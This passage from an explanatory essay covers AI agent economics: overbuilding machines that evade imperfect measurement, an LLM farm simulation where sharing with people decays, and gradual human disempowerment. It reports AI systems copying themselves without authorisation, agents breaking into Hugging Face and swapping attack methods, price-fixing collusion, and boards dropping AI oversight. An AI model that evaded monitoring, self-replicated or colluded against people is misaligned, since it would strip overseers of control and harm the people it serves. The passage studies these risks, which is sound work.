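For price discipline to work across a whole economy, useful AI work has to become more valuable as agents do less of it. That happens when production also needs something whose supply is fixed, such as labour. In Pinter's version of the model with automation, the strength of the effect depends on the combined share of labour and any other scarce input in production:

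rise in marginal profit when useful AI work halves = 2^(labour's share + other scarce inputs' share) − 1

| Labour's share | No other scarce input | Other scarce inputs have a 20% share |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 57% | 80% |
| 40% | 32% | 52% |
| 10% | 7% | 23% |
| 0% | 0% | 15% |

If labour's share falls to zero and nothing else is scarce, diversion no longer affects marginal profit. Useful work earns Omar's agent 2 an hour even if every other agent has stopped working. Shared risk can still lower m to 0.8 and raise diversion to 5.25 hours, and no change in wages will reduce it. If other inputs remain scarce, prices still restrain diversion somewhat. Pinter is thinking of a firm's organisation, but land or energy could have the same effect.

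The prices of goods could also restrain agents, but only when agents in one industry divert more than those in another. If software agents divert more than device agents, software becomes scarce and its price rises, with or without human programmers. If agents in both industries divert in the same proportion, neither good becomes scarcer than the other, so their relative price doesn't change. In an economy without labour or other scarce inputs, agents then have no new reason to stop diverting.

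Weaker restraint doesn't have to mean more diversion, because automation also makes useful AI work more valuable to begin with. Pinter calculated what happens as AI takes over more tasks while capacity stays the same:

| Labour's share | Capacity diverted | Output | Wage | Chance of a common loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 11.4% | 100 | 100 | 5.5% |
| 60% | 8.6% | 103 | 95 | 4.2% |
| 55% | 6.6% | 105 | 89 | 3.2% |

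So partial automation might make agents behave better, at least until firms respond by installing more AI, which increases diversion again. The calculation stops at a labour share of 55%, which is far from an economy that doesn't need human work.

In the same table, wages fall by 11% while output grows by 5%. Pinter assumes that all wages and dividends go to humans, so the extra output counts as a gain for people as a whole, but notes that workers who own no shares may get none of it. Without labour, there would be no wages, and even if Omar's agent worked honestly for all 10 hours, the profit would go to Omar.

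## Does competition favour AI agents that stop providing for people?

In Pinter's model, Omar's agent has fixed goals, and prices change only how it spends its hours. Over longer periods, competition can also change which agents exist. An agent that spends all its earnings on making more agents like itself will multiply faster than one that spends half its earnings on people. Miller and Drexler expected selection to fill software markets with programs that people find useful. Two later models suggest that selection could instead fill an economy with agents that give people little or nothing, even if people started with good agents.

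### Machines that build machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) describe an economy in which AI-run machines produce everything. A machine can make goods for people or build more machines, and it copies its own program onto every machine it builds. People own all the firms and all the electricity. They decide how much power each machine gets and can unplug any machine, but they can't change the programs.

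A machine's program specifies only h, the number of copies the machine builds before it starts making goods for people. Machines last for one round, so each has to build one replacement to keep the economy going. The best program for people has h = 1. A standard machine runs this program, so it builds its replacement and then works for people for the rest of the round. An overbuilder builds more than one copy.

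In this invented example, the goods are crates of food, and building a machine takes as much work as producing one crate. The economy has 100 units of electricity per round, and a machine that gets e units produces 9e ÷ (1 + e) units of output.

| Machines | Output of each | Output spent on replacing machines | Crates of food for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 100 | 350 |
| 200 | 3 | 200 | 400 |
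| 400 | 1.8 | 400 | 320 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 0 |

People get the most food with 200 machines. With more than that, each machine gets less power, and the extra machines use up more output than they add. At 800, each machine has just enough power to replace itself, and there is no food.

### When buyers know the program

Suppose buyers know every machine's h. Greta runs a firm with one machine. A crate of food and a standard machine each sell for $100, and a round's electricity costs $200. A standard machine produces one copy of itself and two crates of food. An overbuilder with h = 1.1 produces 1.1 copies on average and 1.9 crates.

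| | Standard machine | Overbuilder that buyers recognise | Overbuilder that buyers don't recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sold | $200 | $190 | $190 |
| Copies sold | $100 | $0 | $110 |
| Cost of electricity | −$200 | −$200 | −$200 |
| Cost of the machine | −$100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Greta's profit | $0 | −$10 | $0 |

Competition has pushed the profit on a standard machine down to zero. If buyers recognise an overbuilder, they pay nothing for its copies. Greta would lose $10 by running it, so she unplugs it and it leaves no descendants. If buyers don't recognise it, they pay full price for the copies and Greta breaks even, so she has no reason to unplug it. After 50 rounds, one unrecognised overbuilder has more than 100 descendants, while a standard machine still has one.

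This is a strong result in favour of markets, because Greta protects everyone's food supply just by avoiding a $10 loss. But it depends on buyers using what they know. Ely and Szentes show that the economy can also be in equilibrium when every machine sells for the same price, whatever its program. Overbuilders then spread even though everyone can see what they are. Nobody trades overbuilders to begin with, so nothing in the market forces buyers to pay less for them.

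### When buyers almost know the program

Ely and Szentes think it more realistic that people can measure what a machine does but can't fully understand its program. Before buying a machine, people see a measurement of how many copies the seller's machine built:

reading = copies built + error

The error lies between −a and a. A standard machine never has a reading above 1 + a, so anything higher exposes an overbuilder. To give the market every advantage, suppose that people destroy all the copies of any machine they expose. The number of overbuilders that build 1 + ε copies then changes each round by a factor of

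(1 + ε) × G(a − ε)

where G(x) is the chance that the error is at most x. To find out whether a small deviation pays, Ely and Szentes differentiate this expression with respect to h, the number of copies:

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

Here g is the density of the error, or how common errors of a given size are. When h is very close to 1, G is close to 1, and g is close to zero because errors tail off smoothly and the largest ones almost never happen. The expression is therefore positive, so a machine that builds slightly more than one copy spreads.

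In other words, the gain from building ε extra copies is proportional to ε, but the chance of exposure shrinks faster than ε. Suppose that errors never exceed 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards that limit. The chance of exposure is then 50ε²:

| Extra copies (ε) | Chance of exposure | Change in the number of such machines per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
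| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |

Buyers catch enough of the machines that build 2% extra to make them die out, but machines that build 1% extra spread.

Some small deviation always spreads, so the economy can't stay at 200 machines. It can't settle anywhere in between either, because in equilibrium each machine has to replace itself exactly once. Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable equilibrium has no food. People still own everything in that equilibrium, but the price of electricity is zero and the firms earn nothing. The retirees Robin Hanson describes, who live off their property in a world of capable robots, would starve.

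Ely and Szentes don't work out how long the collapse would take, and it could take an extremely long time. In the example, the fastest-growing overbuilders double in number about every 140 rounds. If measurements were ten times as accurate, doubling would take about 14,000 rounds. Better transparency therefore delays the collapse considerably, even if it can't prevent it.

The result also depends on leaving everything to prices. Buyers in the model trust any reading that a standard machine could have produced, because they expect all machines to be standard. Suppose a regulator instead scrapped the copies of every machine with a reading above 1.095, which is slightly below the highest reading a standard machine can produce. Machines that build 0.5% extra copies would lose about 0.5% of their copies to the regulator, so their numbers would hold roughly steady, and machines that build more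 would die out. People would lose about one crate of food in 400 to the extra copies.

The most important assumption, though, is that machines pass on their own programs and people can't replace those programs. If Greta could wipe each new machine and install a program she trusted, deviations couldn't build up, however poor her measurements were. Developers can do this today, since they can make as many exact copies of a finished AI model as they like.

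### Farms that share their beer

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) assumes a bleaker situation in which AI agents make all economic decisions and people have no control left. He asks whether the agents could keep one another generous to people.

The main experiment is a simulated economy of 100 farms, half of them growing barley and half growing hops. Each farm has a constitution, a short list of written principles, and OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna makes the farm's decisions by following it. Each round has five stages:

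1. Each farm chooses between two seeds. Some colours yield more than others, and rotten seeds yield nothing.
2. The simulation randomly pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. Each agent reads the other's constitution and decides whether to trade. They get beer only if both agree.
3. Each farm decides how much of its beer to give to people, and invests the rest in expansion.
4. Each farm revises its constitution in the light of the round, mainly to record useful lessons.
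5. Forty farms close and new ones replace them. The more a farm has invested, the better its chance of winning a new farm, which inherits its constitution.

Chassang compared three starting constitutions, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each. All three told farms to give people at least half of their beer.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer reaching people | Beer for people | Total beer | Pairings that led to trade |
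|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, and trade with anyone | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't promise to share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective themselves | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |

These figures are averages over whole runs. In rounds 80 to 100, only about 6% of the beer reached people. The farms dropped their principles gradually. Some promises to share became weaker or conditional, and others gave way to notes about which seeds grew best, because a constitution could hold only ten principles.

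Random rewriting probably contributed to the decline alongside competition. In every round, each farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its ten slots from scratch, using only the latest results. At that rate, a given principle has about an 8% chance of surviving 100 rounds untouched, even if generous farms grow as fast as selfish ones. Handing out new farms at random would show how much of the decline came from competition. All three constitutions faced the same rate of random rewriting, so the differences between them suggest that the trading rules helped.

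### What refusing to trade achieves

Suppose that some farms give away half their beer and selfish farms give away nothing. If everyone trades with everyone, selfish farms always have twice as much to invest, so they take over. But no farm can make beer alone. If sharing farms trade only with one another, selfish farms can trade only among themselves. With s as the proportion of beer that sharing farms give away and u as the proportion of farms that are selfish, the average investment is

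sharing farms: (1 − s) × (1 − u)

selfish farms: u

| Proportion of farms that are selfish | Investment by a sharing farm (s = 0.5) | Investment by a selfish farm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.90 |

When only a few farms are selfish and many share, the selfish ones can hardly find partners, so they shrink. Once they make up more than a third of all farms, they outgrow the sharing ones.

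Refusing selfish partners isn't enough, because some farms may share their beer but trade with anyone. Farms that refuse only selfish partners still trade with these unselective farms. The unselective farms get at least as much trade as the stricter ones, and more whenever a selfish farm turns up, so they can spread. Selfish farms then have partners again. Farms with the strictest constitution prevent this by also refusing unselective partners. Chassang proves that in a very large population this rule survives any rare mutation, because the farms that follow it refuse to trade with the mutants.

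Strictness lowers production, since every refusal wastes barley and hops that could have become beer. Total production was 23% lower under the strictest constitution than under the most trusting one. People received a larger share of the beer under the strictest constitution than under simple refusal, but production was so much lower that they got only 60 more units, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

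### Why the rule gives way

Real populations are finite and mutations keep happening, so sooner or later enough selfish farms appear by chance to pass the one-third mark, and then they take over. It is harder for sharing farms to recover, because they have to grow from almost nothing to two-thirds of all farms.

Chassang calculates how much this matters when mutations are very rare, equally likely in both directions, and only one farm changes hands at a time. The population then spends nearly all its time either entirely sharing or entirely selfish. With N farms, the fraction of time it spends sharing is

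(1 − s)^(N−1) ÷ [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)]

For s = 0.5 and N = 10, (1 − s)^9 is 1/512, so the answer is 1/513, or about 0.2%. One selfish farm has a 2.6% chance of taking over from nine sharing farms, compared with 0.005% for one sharing farm among nine selfish ones.

A larger population favours selfish farms even more, but it also makes takeovers much rarer. With 100 farms, a single selfish farm has about 4 chances in a billion billion of taking over. The formula therefore can't explain by itself why sharing collapsed within 100 rounds of the experiment. Constitutions changed constantly in the experiment, and 40 farms changed hands every round, so selfish farms could spread without a long run of luck. The formula also assumes that a selfish farm is as likely to become generous as a generous farm is to become selfish. Chassang calls this optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a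 principle than to rediscover it.

### Rules that bend under pressure

Chassang suggests that farms might do better if they followed their principles only some of the time. In the theoretical version, "pragmatic" farms share their beer and refuse to trade with outsiders only when they form a large majority. When they are a minority, they trade with everyone and keep all their beer, so selfish farms can't outgrow them. If sharing means giving away half their beer, they must make up at least two-thirds of the population before they start. Chassang proves that, when mutations are very rare, a population of pragmatic and selfish farms is then entirely pragmatic at least half the time, however many farms there are.

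The experiment used a milder version. Farms gave at least half of their beer to people if their trading partner had promised to share, and 30% otherwise. They also relaxed their trading rules whenever the average share reaching people fell below 40%. Over whole runs, people received 33.0% of the beer. That came to 4,334 units, about a quarter more than under the strictest constitution, even though the farms traded no more often. Sharing still declined over time but stayed higher throughout than with either kind of unconditional refusal.

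Pragmatic farms also had an advantage with weaker models. They gave people 34.4% of the beer in ten runs on Qwen3-8B and 42.1% in a single run on gpt-5-mini. Refusing unselective partners helped less consistently. The constitution with that rule did worse than simple refusal when Chassang changed how the gpt-5-mini simulation picked principles to rewrite.

Under the theoretical rule, people get nothing until pragmatic farms have a large majority. Until then, a pragmatic farm behaves exactly like a selfish one and differs only in its constitution. A selfish agent could therefore gain by writing down a promise to share later and never keeping it.

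The scheme works only if agents can read one another's real rules, which Chassang recognises may be hard to arrange. Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its Claude models, for example, but outsiders would have trouble checking that Claude applies it in every important decision. Agents might instead judge one another by past choices, though that wouldn't distinguish a pragmatic farm from a selfish one. The farms must also need one another, because refusing to trade wouldn't restrain a farm that could grow both barley and hops.

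### Are developers more like breeders?

In both models, AI agents can pass on their own traits. Many people doubt that AI development works like this. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue for this doubt in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will tend to make AI systems selfish. Selection occurs whenever individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and multiply, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet these conditions. He expects that companies and governments will adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and that those agents will tend to deceive, seek power and have weak moral limits.

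Boudry and Friederich answer that dogs meet the same conditions, yet people bred many of them to be gentle and obedient and prevented aggressive ones from having puppies. In their view, who controls reproduction matters most. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build it, not because GPT-4 fought other models and reproduced. They don't claim that breeding guarantees safety, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and armies may want lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision would be very dangerous.

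They don't think competition between companies has to undermine this control. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators care about crashes. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the costs that followed the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed its poor security.

But crashes are easy to notice, and breeders can select only for what they notice. Developers who keep whichever agents sell best could repeat the tutoring company's mistake, even if no agent copies itself.

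Boudry and Friederich write that they know of no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Ely and Szentes come close to giving one. In their model, people choose which machines to run, much as breeders choose dogs, and overbuilders still take over because each deviation is too small to catch. But unlike a breeder, who needs living dogs, a developer can go back to an older model and copy it exactly. As long as developers do this when something goes wrong, Boudry and Friederich are probably right.

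The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment determines what reproduces. After Boudry objected that AI is still fully domesticated, they answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong too, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and testing may never reveal a rare but catastrophic fault. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders chose dogs by their outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a faulty model could harm far more people than a badly bred dog, because a developer may run millions of copies of it.

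Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. The systems did not evolve in these experiments, but the ability to copy themselves is one of those they would need to evolve outside human control.

Boudry quotes Eric Drexler, the co-designer of agoric systems, as saying that developers select among parameters, architectures and training procedures, not among whole systems struggling to survive. This describes how developers make models, but traits can also spread among agents after their release. In 2026, OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face used an improvised message board to exchange methods of attack. Chassang notes, from published investigations, that a later agent adopted an earlier one's findings, along with its mistaken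 belief about how the scoring worked, and then organised hundreds of agents to continue the project. Another agent read the board, judged the activity clearly unethical and declined to join. Ideas therefore passed between agents without any developer choosing them, though this falls far short of farms inheriting constitutions.

Weak safeguards could make such transmission worse. Antibiotic doses too low to stop bacteria favour resistant strains. Chassang warns that AI agents could similarly learn from weak defences how to get around them, and then share what they learned in files and prompts.

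Despite their disagreements, these writers want similar rules about AI reproduction. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, reports that the three scientists want people to keep complete, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of agents that copy themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators will need measurable thresholds to tell when a group of agents becomes able to evolve.

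### Would competing agents cooperate with people?

Competition can reward cooperation as well as selfishness. Human kindness and fairness emerged under fierce competition, partly because people who helped one another and punished cheats did better than people who fought alone. This kind of cooperation tends to last when no one can overpower everybody else, both sides gain from dealing with each other, and partners meet again and remember who cheated. AI agents might meet some of these conditions better than people do, because they could have excellent memories and might be able to inspect one another's programs.

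However, cooperation among agents doesn't have to include people. The vending agents cooperated to fix prices at their customers' expense. Chassang points out that punishing selfish members can make a human group more successful, whereas giving people beer doesn't help any farm expand. Late in the experiment, the farms still refused many trades. This selectiveness was supposed to protect their generosity to people, but by then they were giving people very little.

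People would have a better chance if they controlled something that agents needed and could give it to the ones that helped them. Suppose people supplied the farms' seeds and saved the best for farms that shared. Even if every farm traded with every other, a farm that gave away half its beer could keep up with a selfish one if its harvest were twice as large. In Ely and Szentes's economy, people control the electricity that machines need, but they can't tell reliably enough which machines to unplug.

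## Could an economy of AI agents grow while people lose influence over it?

Ely and Szentes's machines crowd people out by building too many copies of themselves. But an economy could also gradually stop serving people without any agent copying itself, if companies increasingly sold to one another instead of to human customers. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profit. An automated fund buys the shares. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere,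 the economy could grow for centuries with hardly any of it serving people.

### Firms that trade only with each other

In Alexander's smallest example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to produce steel. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 12 tonnes before it wears out. A hundred robots then produce enough steel for 120 new ones, so their number grows by a fifth each round. The companies need no other customers and could carry on until they ran out of ore.

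Such a loop is bad for people only if nobody ever takes anything out of it. If somebody owns the two companies and takes the extra 200 tonnes each round to build hospitals, there are still a hundred robots and people are better off.

Alexander gives a good reason to expect companies to stay tied to people. As in Miller and Drexler's argument, demand traces back to people because the first companies had nobody else to sell to. People also funded the first companies, so even if companies own other companies, the chain of ownership should end with human shareholders, though Alexander isn't quite sure of this. Nobody has a reason to fund a loop of companies that gives nothing back, so such loops should form only by accident.

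He worries that a long chain of companies could drift away from what people want by accident, because each serves its customer slightly wrongly. Suppose each company's aims point one degree away from those of the company it sells to. If all the errors go the same way, the hundredth company's aims point 100 degrees away from what people want, which is slightly backwards. If the errors go left or right at random, the typical total is only √100 = 10 degrees. So small errors are fairly harmless unless they have a common cause, such as companies all using similar AI models or all favouring what is easy to measure.

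Some people want to remove human intermediaries on purpose. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes using a blockchain, a shared record of payments that no bank controls, so that agents no longer need people to open accounts, sign contracts or process payments. The paper treats agents that depend on human intermediaries as tools and argues that independence would make them participants. An agent without a bank account can still have a human owner, but the owner is harder to find. Alexander imagined a ride-hailing program that pays for its own computing out of fares. A government could arrest its programmer, but the program would keep running unless the police also arrested every driver and passenger.

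Agents also seem able to start trading without being told to. In the experiments described in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating. They began to produce things, exchange them and temporarily support one another, although their instructions didn't mention economics. But the researchers had designed the environment so that agents had to earn their energy, which agents don't have to do when a company pays their computing bills.

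In another model, from *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026), humans and AI agents might stop trading with each other. Two parties buy from each other in equilibrium only if each can at least double its marginal utility by doing so. In textbook models of trade, any gain is enough, so the result depends heavily on how the paper models trade. Even if the result is right, the end of this trade wouldn't by itself ruin people, who could still grow food and cut hair for one another. But they would need land and energy, which the automated companies would also want.

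### The production web

Andrew Critch tells a longer version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He calls the network of automated companies a "production web", and it grows like this:

1. Software companies sell an AI assistant that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their jobs.
2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the rest follow.
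3. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade mostly with each other, because they close deals faster than people can.
4. Together they can build almost anything without help from outside. They retire their human workers on generous terms.
5. People get a flood of cheap goods. Regulators struggle to prove any harm, because competition law asks mainly whether consumers are worse off.
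6. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content.
7. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they can't live without the companies. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

Critch tells several versions of the story with the parts rearranged. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and boom, so the strict countries give in. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so changing the group's plan may be easier than holding one person back. Similarly, fixing or shutting down a single AI company might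 achieve very little.

The last two steps could happen partly because the objectives of Critch's companies don't quite match what their shareholders want. Those objectives come from training that rewarded productive business practices. An AI chief executive that shared its shareholders' goals would presumably warn them before the oxygen ran out, and it would have plenty of customers for clean water. But competition could make matters worse even with fairly loyal systems. Suppose the AI chief executive meets the board every week to check that its plans are acceptable. A rival drops its meetings and starts winning contracts, so the board makes the meetings monthly, then yearly. Every board might prefer that all of them kept the weekly meetings, but any board that did so on its own would risk losing contracts to its rivals.

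This explains how people could lose track of what companies are doing. It is a much weaker explanation of why the companies would let their owners die, because an instruction like "keep the air breathable" doesn't require regular supervision.

### What people are needed for

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues turned these stories into a general argument. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture in small steps rather than through a sudden takeover. People influence these systems partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible source of influence matters more, which is that the systems stop working if people don't take part. A ruler who doesn't care about children may still build schools because factories and armies need people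 who can read, but the ruler loses that reason if machines can do the work.

The economic part of the argument contains three separate claims, and someone could accept the first without accepting the others.

**Wages.** Labour has received about 60% of US output for more than a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. AI might take over nearly all tasks, including new ones. Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all economically valuable work) and finds that wages eventually settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. If $3 of computing replaces an hour of an accountant's time, the accountant can't charge much more than $3 an hour. Wages can stay above zero, but labour's share of output approaches zero because output keeps growing with computing power.

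Wages may also rise before they fall. In a scenario that Kulveit and colleagues take from earlier simulations, wages grow while people still do the tasks that machines can't, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. A few years of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence against the claim that people could lose influence as the economy grows.

**Consumer demand.** Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy. People can reliably buy coffee because thousands of strangers can make money by growing, shipping and brewing it, and this depends on customers having money, mostly from work. If wages disappear and nothing replaces them, companies will respond less to what people want. This can happen even while people get richer. Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 and consumer spending grows from 70 to 100. People can buy over 40% more than before, but their purchases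 guide 10% of the economy instead of 70%.

Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. They call disempowerment *absolute* if people struggle to meet their basic needs, for instance because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

Consumer spending is an imperfect measure, however. If the other 900 units are investments that people own and will one day spend, people have only postponed their consumption, as a farmer does by planting grain instead of eating it. The claim therefore depends on whether the investments ever pay out, and to whom.

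**Property and the state.** People who don't earn wages need property or help from the government, and property is worth little unless courts and police protect it. States have had good reason to protect citizens' interests because they need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey the law without constant force. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do the policing, those reasons weaken. Machines built to obey might also never refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers can.

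The evidence for this claim comes from rentier states, which live mostly on income from resources such as oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares them to future states that live on AI revenue, and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for many public jobs and a lot of health care. But their citizens have far less say over the government than people in most rich countries, so these countries are better examples of relative than of absolute disempowerment. Norway also sells a lot of oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, although Norway still needs its workers, which a state living on AI revenue might not.

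The argument depends mostly on this third claim. If wages vanish, people can still direct the economy with what they own, as long as everybody has secure property. Without that security, nothing else on the list protects them.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to repair the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, would move the problem from the economy to the state. Redistribution would make up for people's economic losses but leave them more dependent on the state, which might be losing its own reasons to listen to them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to bargain with them, but once they depend on its payments, it has more bargaining power than they do.

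Culture could weaken both. In the past, an idea that ruined the people who believed it tended to die out with them. If AI systems write most of the articles, songs and arguments, and also decide which ones to pass on, such an idea could survive without them. For example, the idea that people ought to hand over power to AI might spread widely.

People could lose power without anyone planning to take it from them. Companies that replace their workers could make larger profits and spend part of the money on lobbying against limits on automation. They could also pay for media that make the limits look foolish, much as tobacco companies once influenced both politicians and public opinion. Voters might then elect a government that removes the limits, and profits would rise again.

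The links between the economy and politics can also help people keep their influence. People start out with both money and votes, and while they still have them, they can use each to protect the other. Kulveit and colleagues show that these links don't automatically protect people, but that isn't enough to show that the links will harm them.

### The case that owners will be fine

The most thorough reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay from August 2025. It accepts that people will stop earning wages, and argues that they can keep control anyway:

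- Income that stops going to workers goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition pushes an owner to let AI systems run a business without supervision, but it gives the owner no reason to let them keep the profits.
- If AI systems did earn wages, they would earn very little. Anyone can make more copies of a good worker as long as computing is available, so competition would drive its pay down to its running costs and leave it nothing to save.
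- If AI systems somehow earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give it to people.
- Owners don't need to understand the new economy, because AI advisers can invest for them as venture capitalists do today.
- People with money would still choose what to read and watch. Those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy the ones who flourished.
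- The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of any disaster. They number perhaps dozens of people, so they could agree to prevent it.

The essay also questions whether losing control would always be bad. People are often selfish and badly informed, so if AI systems had good aims, it might be a mistake not to let them make many decisions. Because the process is gradual, people could also study it as it happened, with help from millions of AI researchers. In the essay's estimate, everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

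This is a strong objection to the claim that *humanity* will lose control but, as the essay recognises, a much weaker reason to think that most people will keep it. Only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on, and the essay expects power to become very concentrated among them. *Capital in the 22nd Century* suggests that this concentration would grow because rich owners earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments did better than smaller ones, probably because they could hire better managers and make investments that others couldn't. A billionaire's adviser might likewise be more skilled than a teacher's and have access to more investments.

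As a remedy, the essay suggests that the state could tax AI companies, give everyone a sum to invest, and let people spend only the interest. Everybody would then have a permanent income, and the state wouldn't have to decide each year whether to pay it. A government could still confiscate the savings, but it usually finds that harder than cutting a benefit, so this plan is better than an annual payment.

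### Can people hold on to what they own?

Beren Millidge thinks owners of capital would gradually lose their position even if nobody took their property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government when industry arrived, so they should have been ideally placed to benefit. Within a century or two, they had little influence. Most of the growth happened in factories and railways rather than farmland, and its gains went largely to newcomers. Many of these newcomers started with a small loan and reinvested their profits.

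A modern owner who tried to buy a little of everything through index funds would miss much of the growth in a revolution, because it happens in companies that don't yet trade on a stock exchange. One reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Others replied that AI systems faced the same barrier. The barrier would therefore make some people richer than others without necessarily making AI systems richer than people.

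Millidge argues that some wealth will nevertheless leak to AI agents. An owner who hires an agent to build a new kind of factory doesn't know exactly what the factory will earn, so the owner can't set terms that capture all the earnings. The agent can reinvest whatever it keeps. The table shows the effect if people owned everything at first, total wealth then doubled ten times, and a fixed share of the growth on people's wealth leaked to agents that saved all of it.

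| Part of the growth that leaks | People's share of wealth at the end | People's wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

Millidge guesses that today's established owners capture less than half of new value, which is closest to the bottom row, where people are enormously richer but own very little of the economy. He expects roughly this outcome over decades or centuries, with living standards probably much higher than now. The danger is that scarce things become less affordable. If the price of land rises as fast as total wealth, it goes up 1,024 times, and a renter who has become 58 times richer can afford only about an eighteenth as much land as before.

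This loss of influence depends on agents being able to keep money. Today's newcomers to the economy are people, who have a legal right to what they earn. A law could deny that right to AI systems, and Millidge himself sees little economic incentive to build agents that work for themselves. He wants governments to prevent populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. *How to Count AIs* (2026) recommends companies that AI systems run but people own. It considers the worry that these companies would hasten human disempowerment, but argues that AI will play a growing part in the economy anyway and that a human owner does not want company money spent on an AI system's private goals.

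That reply assumes the owner can tell when something is wrong. Shareholders already know far less about a company than its managers do, and mostly step in when something has gone badly wrong. If the managers are AI systems that are faster and smarter than any shareholder, people might legally own a company for many years after losing any real influence over it.

The British monarchy is the favourite example of such a change. In the comments under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit noted that the United Kingdom still collects taxes in the name of His Majesty, who once had a lot of say in how to spend them and now has almost none. Another reader objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and after the French Revolution, later kings could see what might happen if they resisted. If so, the example supports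 the older fear of a violent takeover at least as well as the fear of a gradual one. The reader is right about how the change began, but the example also shows that a title can long outlast the power behind it, which is a possibility the owners' argument needs to rule out.

Richard Ngo explains in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026) why economists may overlook this kind of weakness. He uses "autonomy" to mean, roughly, the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others turn hostile. Economists usually study the effects of small changes, but political power often depends on the worst that could happen. A tyrant who executes a few people a year can control a whole country, because everyone else tries not to be next. In one of Ngo's examples, moving American factories abroad made goods cheaper but left most of the US military's supply chains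 dependent on China.

Ngo lists several economic ideas about advanced AI that he thinks deserve the same criticism, including Krier's bargaining agents, but leaves the details to the reader. The criticism applies naturally to people who live on dividends. In an ordinary year, a retired teacher with a good portfolio may be much better off than a nurse with a job, but only the nurse can go on strike if the government turns against them both. Losing savings is also less serious for someone who can still earn a wage. Ngo admits that economic thinkers have made some very good predictions about AI, including the huge investment in it, and suggests that their methods may work best while institutions stay stable.

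*Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), by Kulveit, similarly criticizes economists' models for letting the numbers change while keeping the structure of society fixed. In such a model, owners remain owners because the equations don't include anyone who could decide otherwise.

### Would a loyal agent for everyone be enough?

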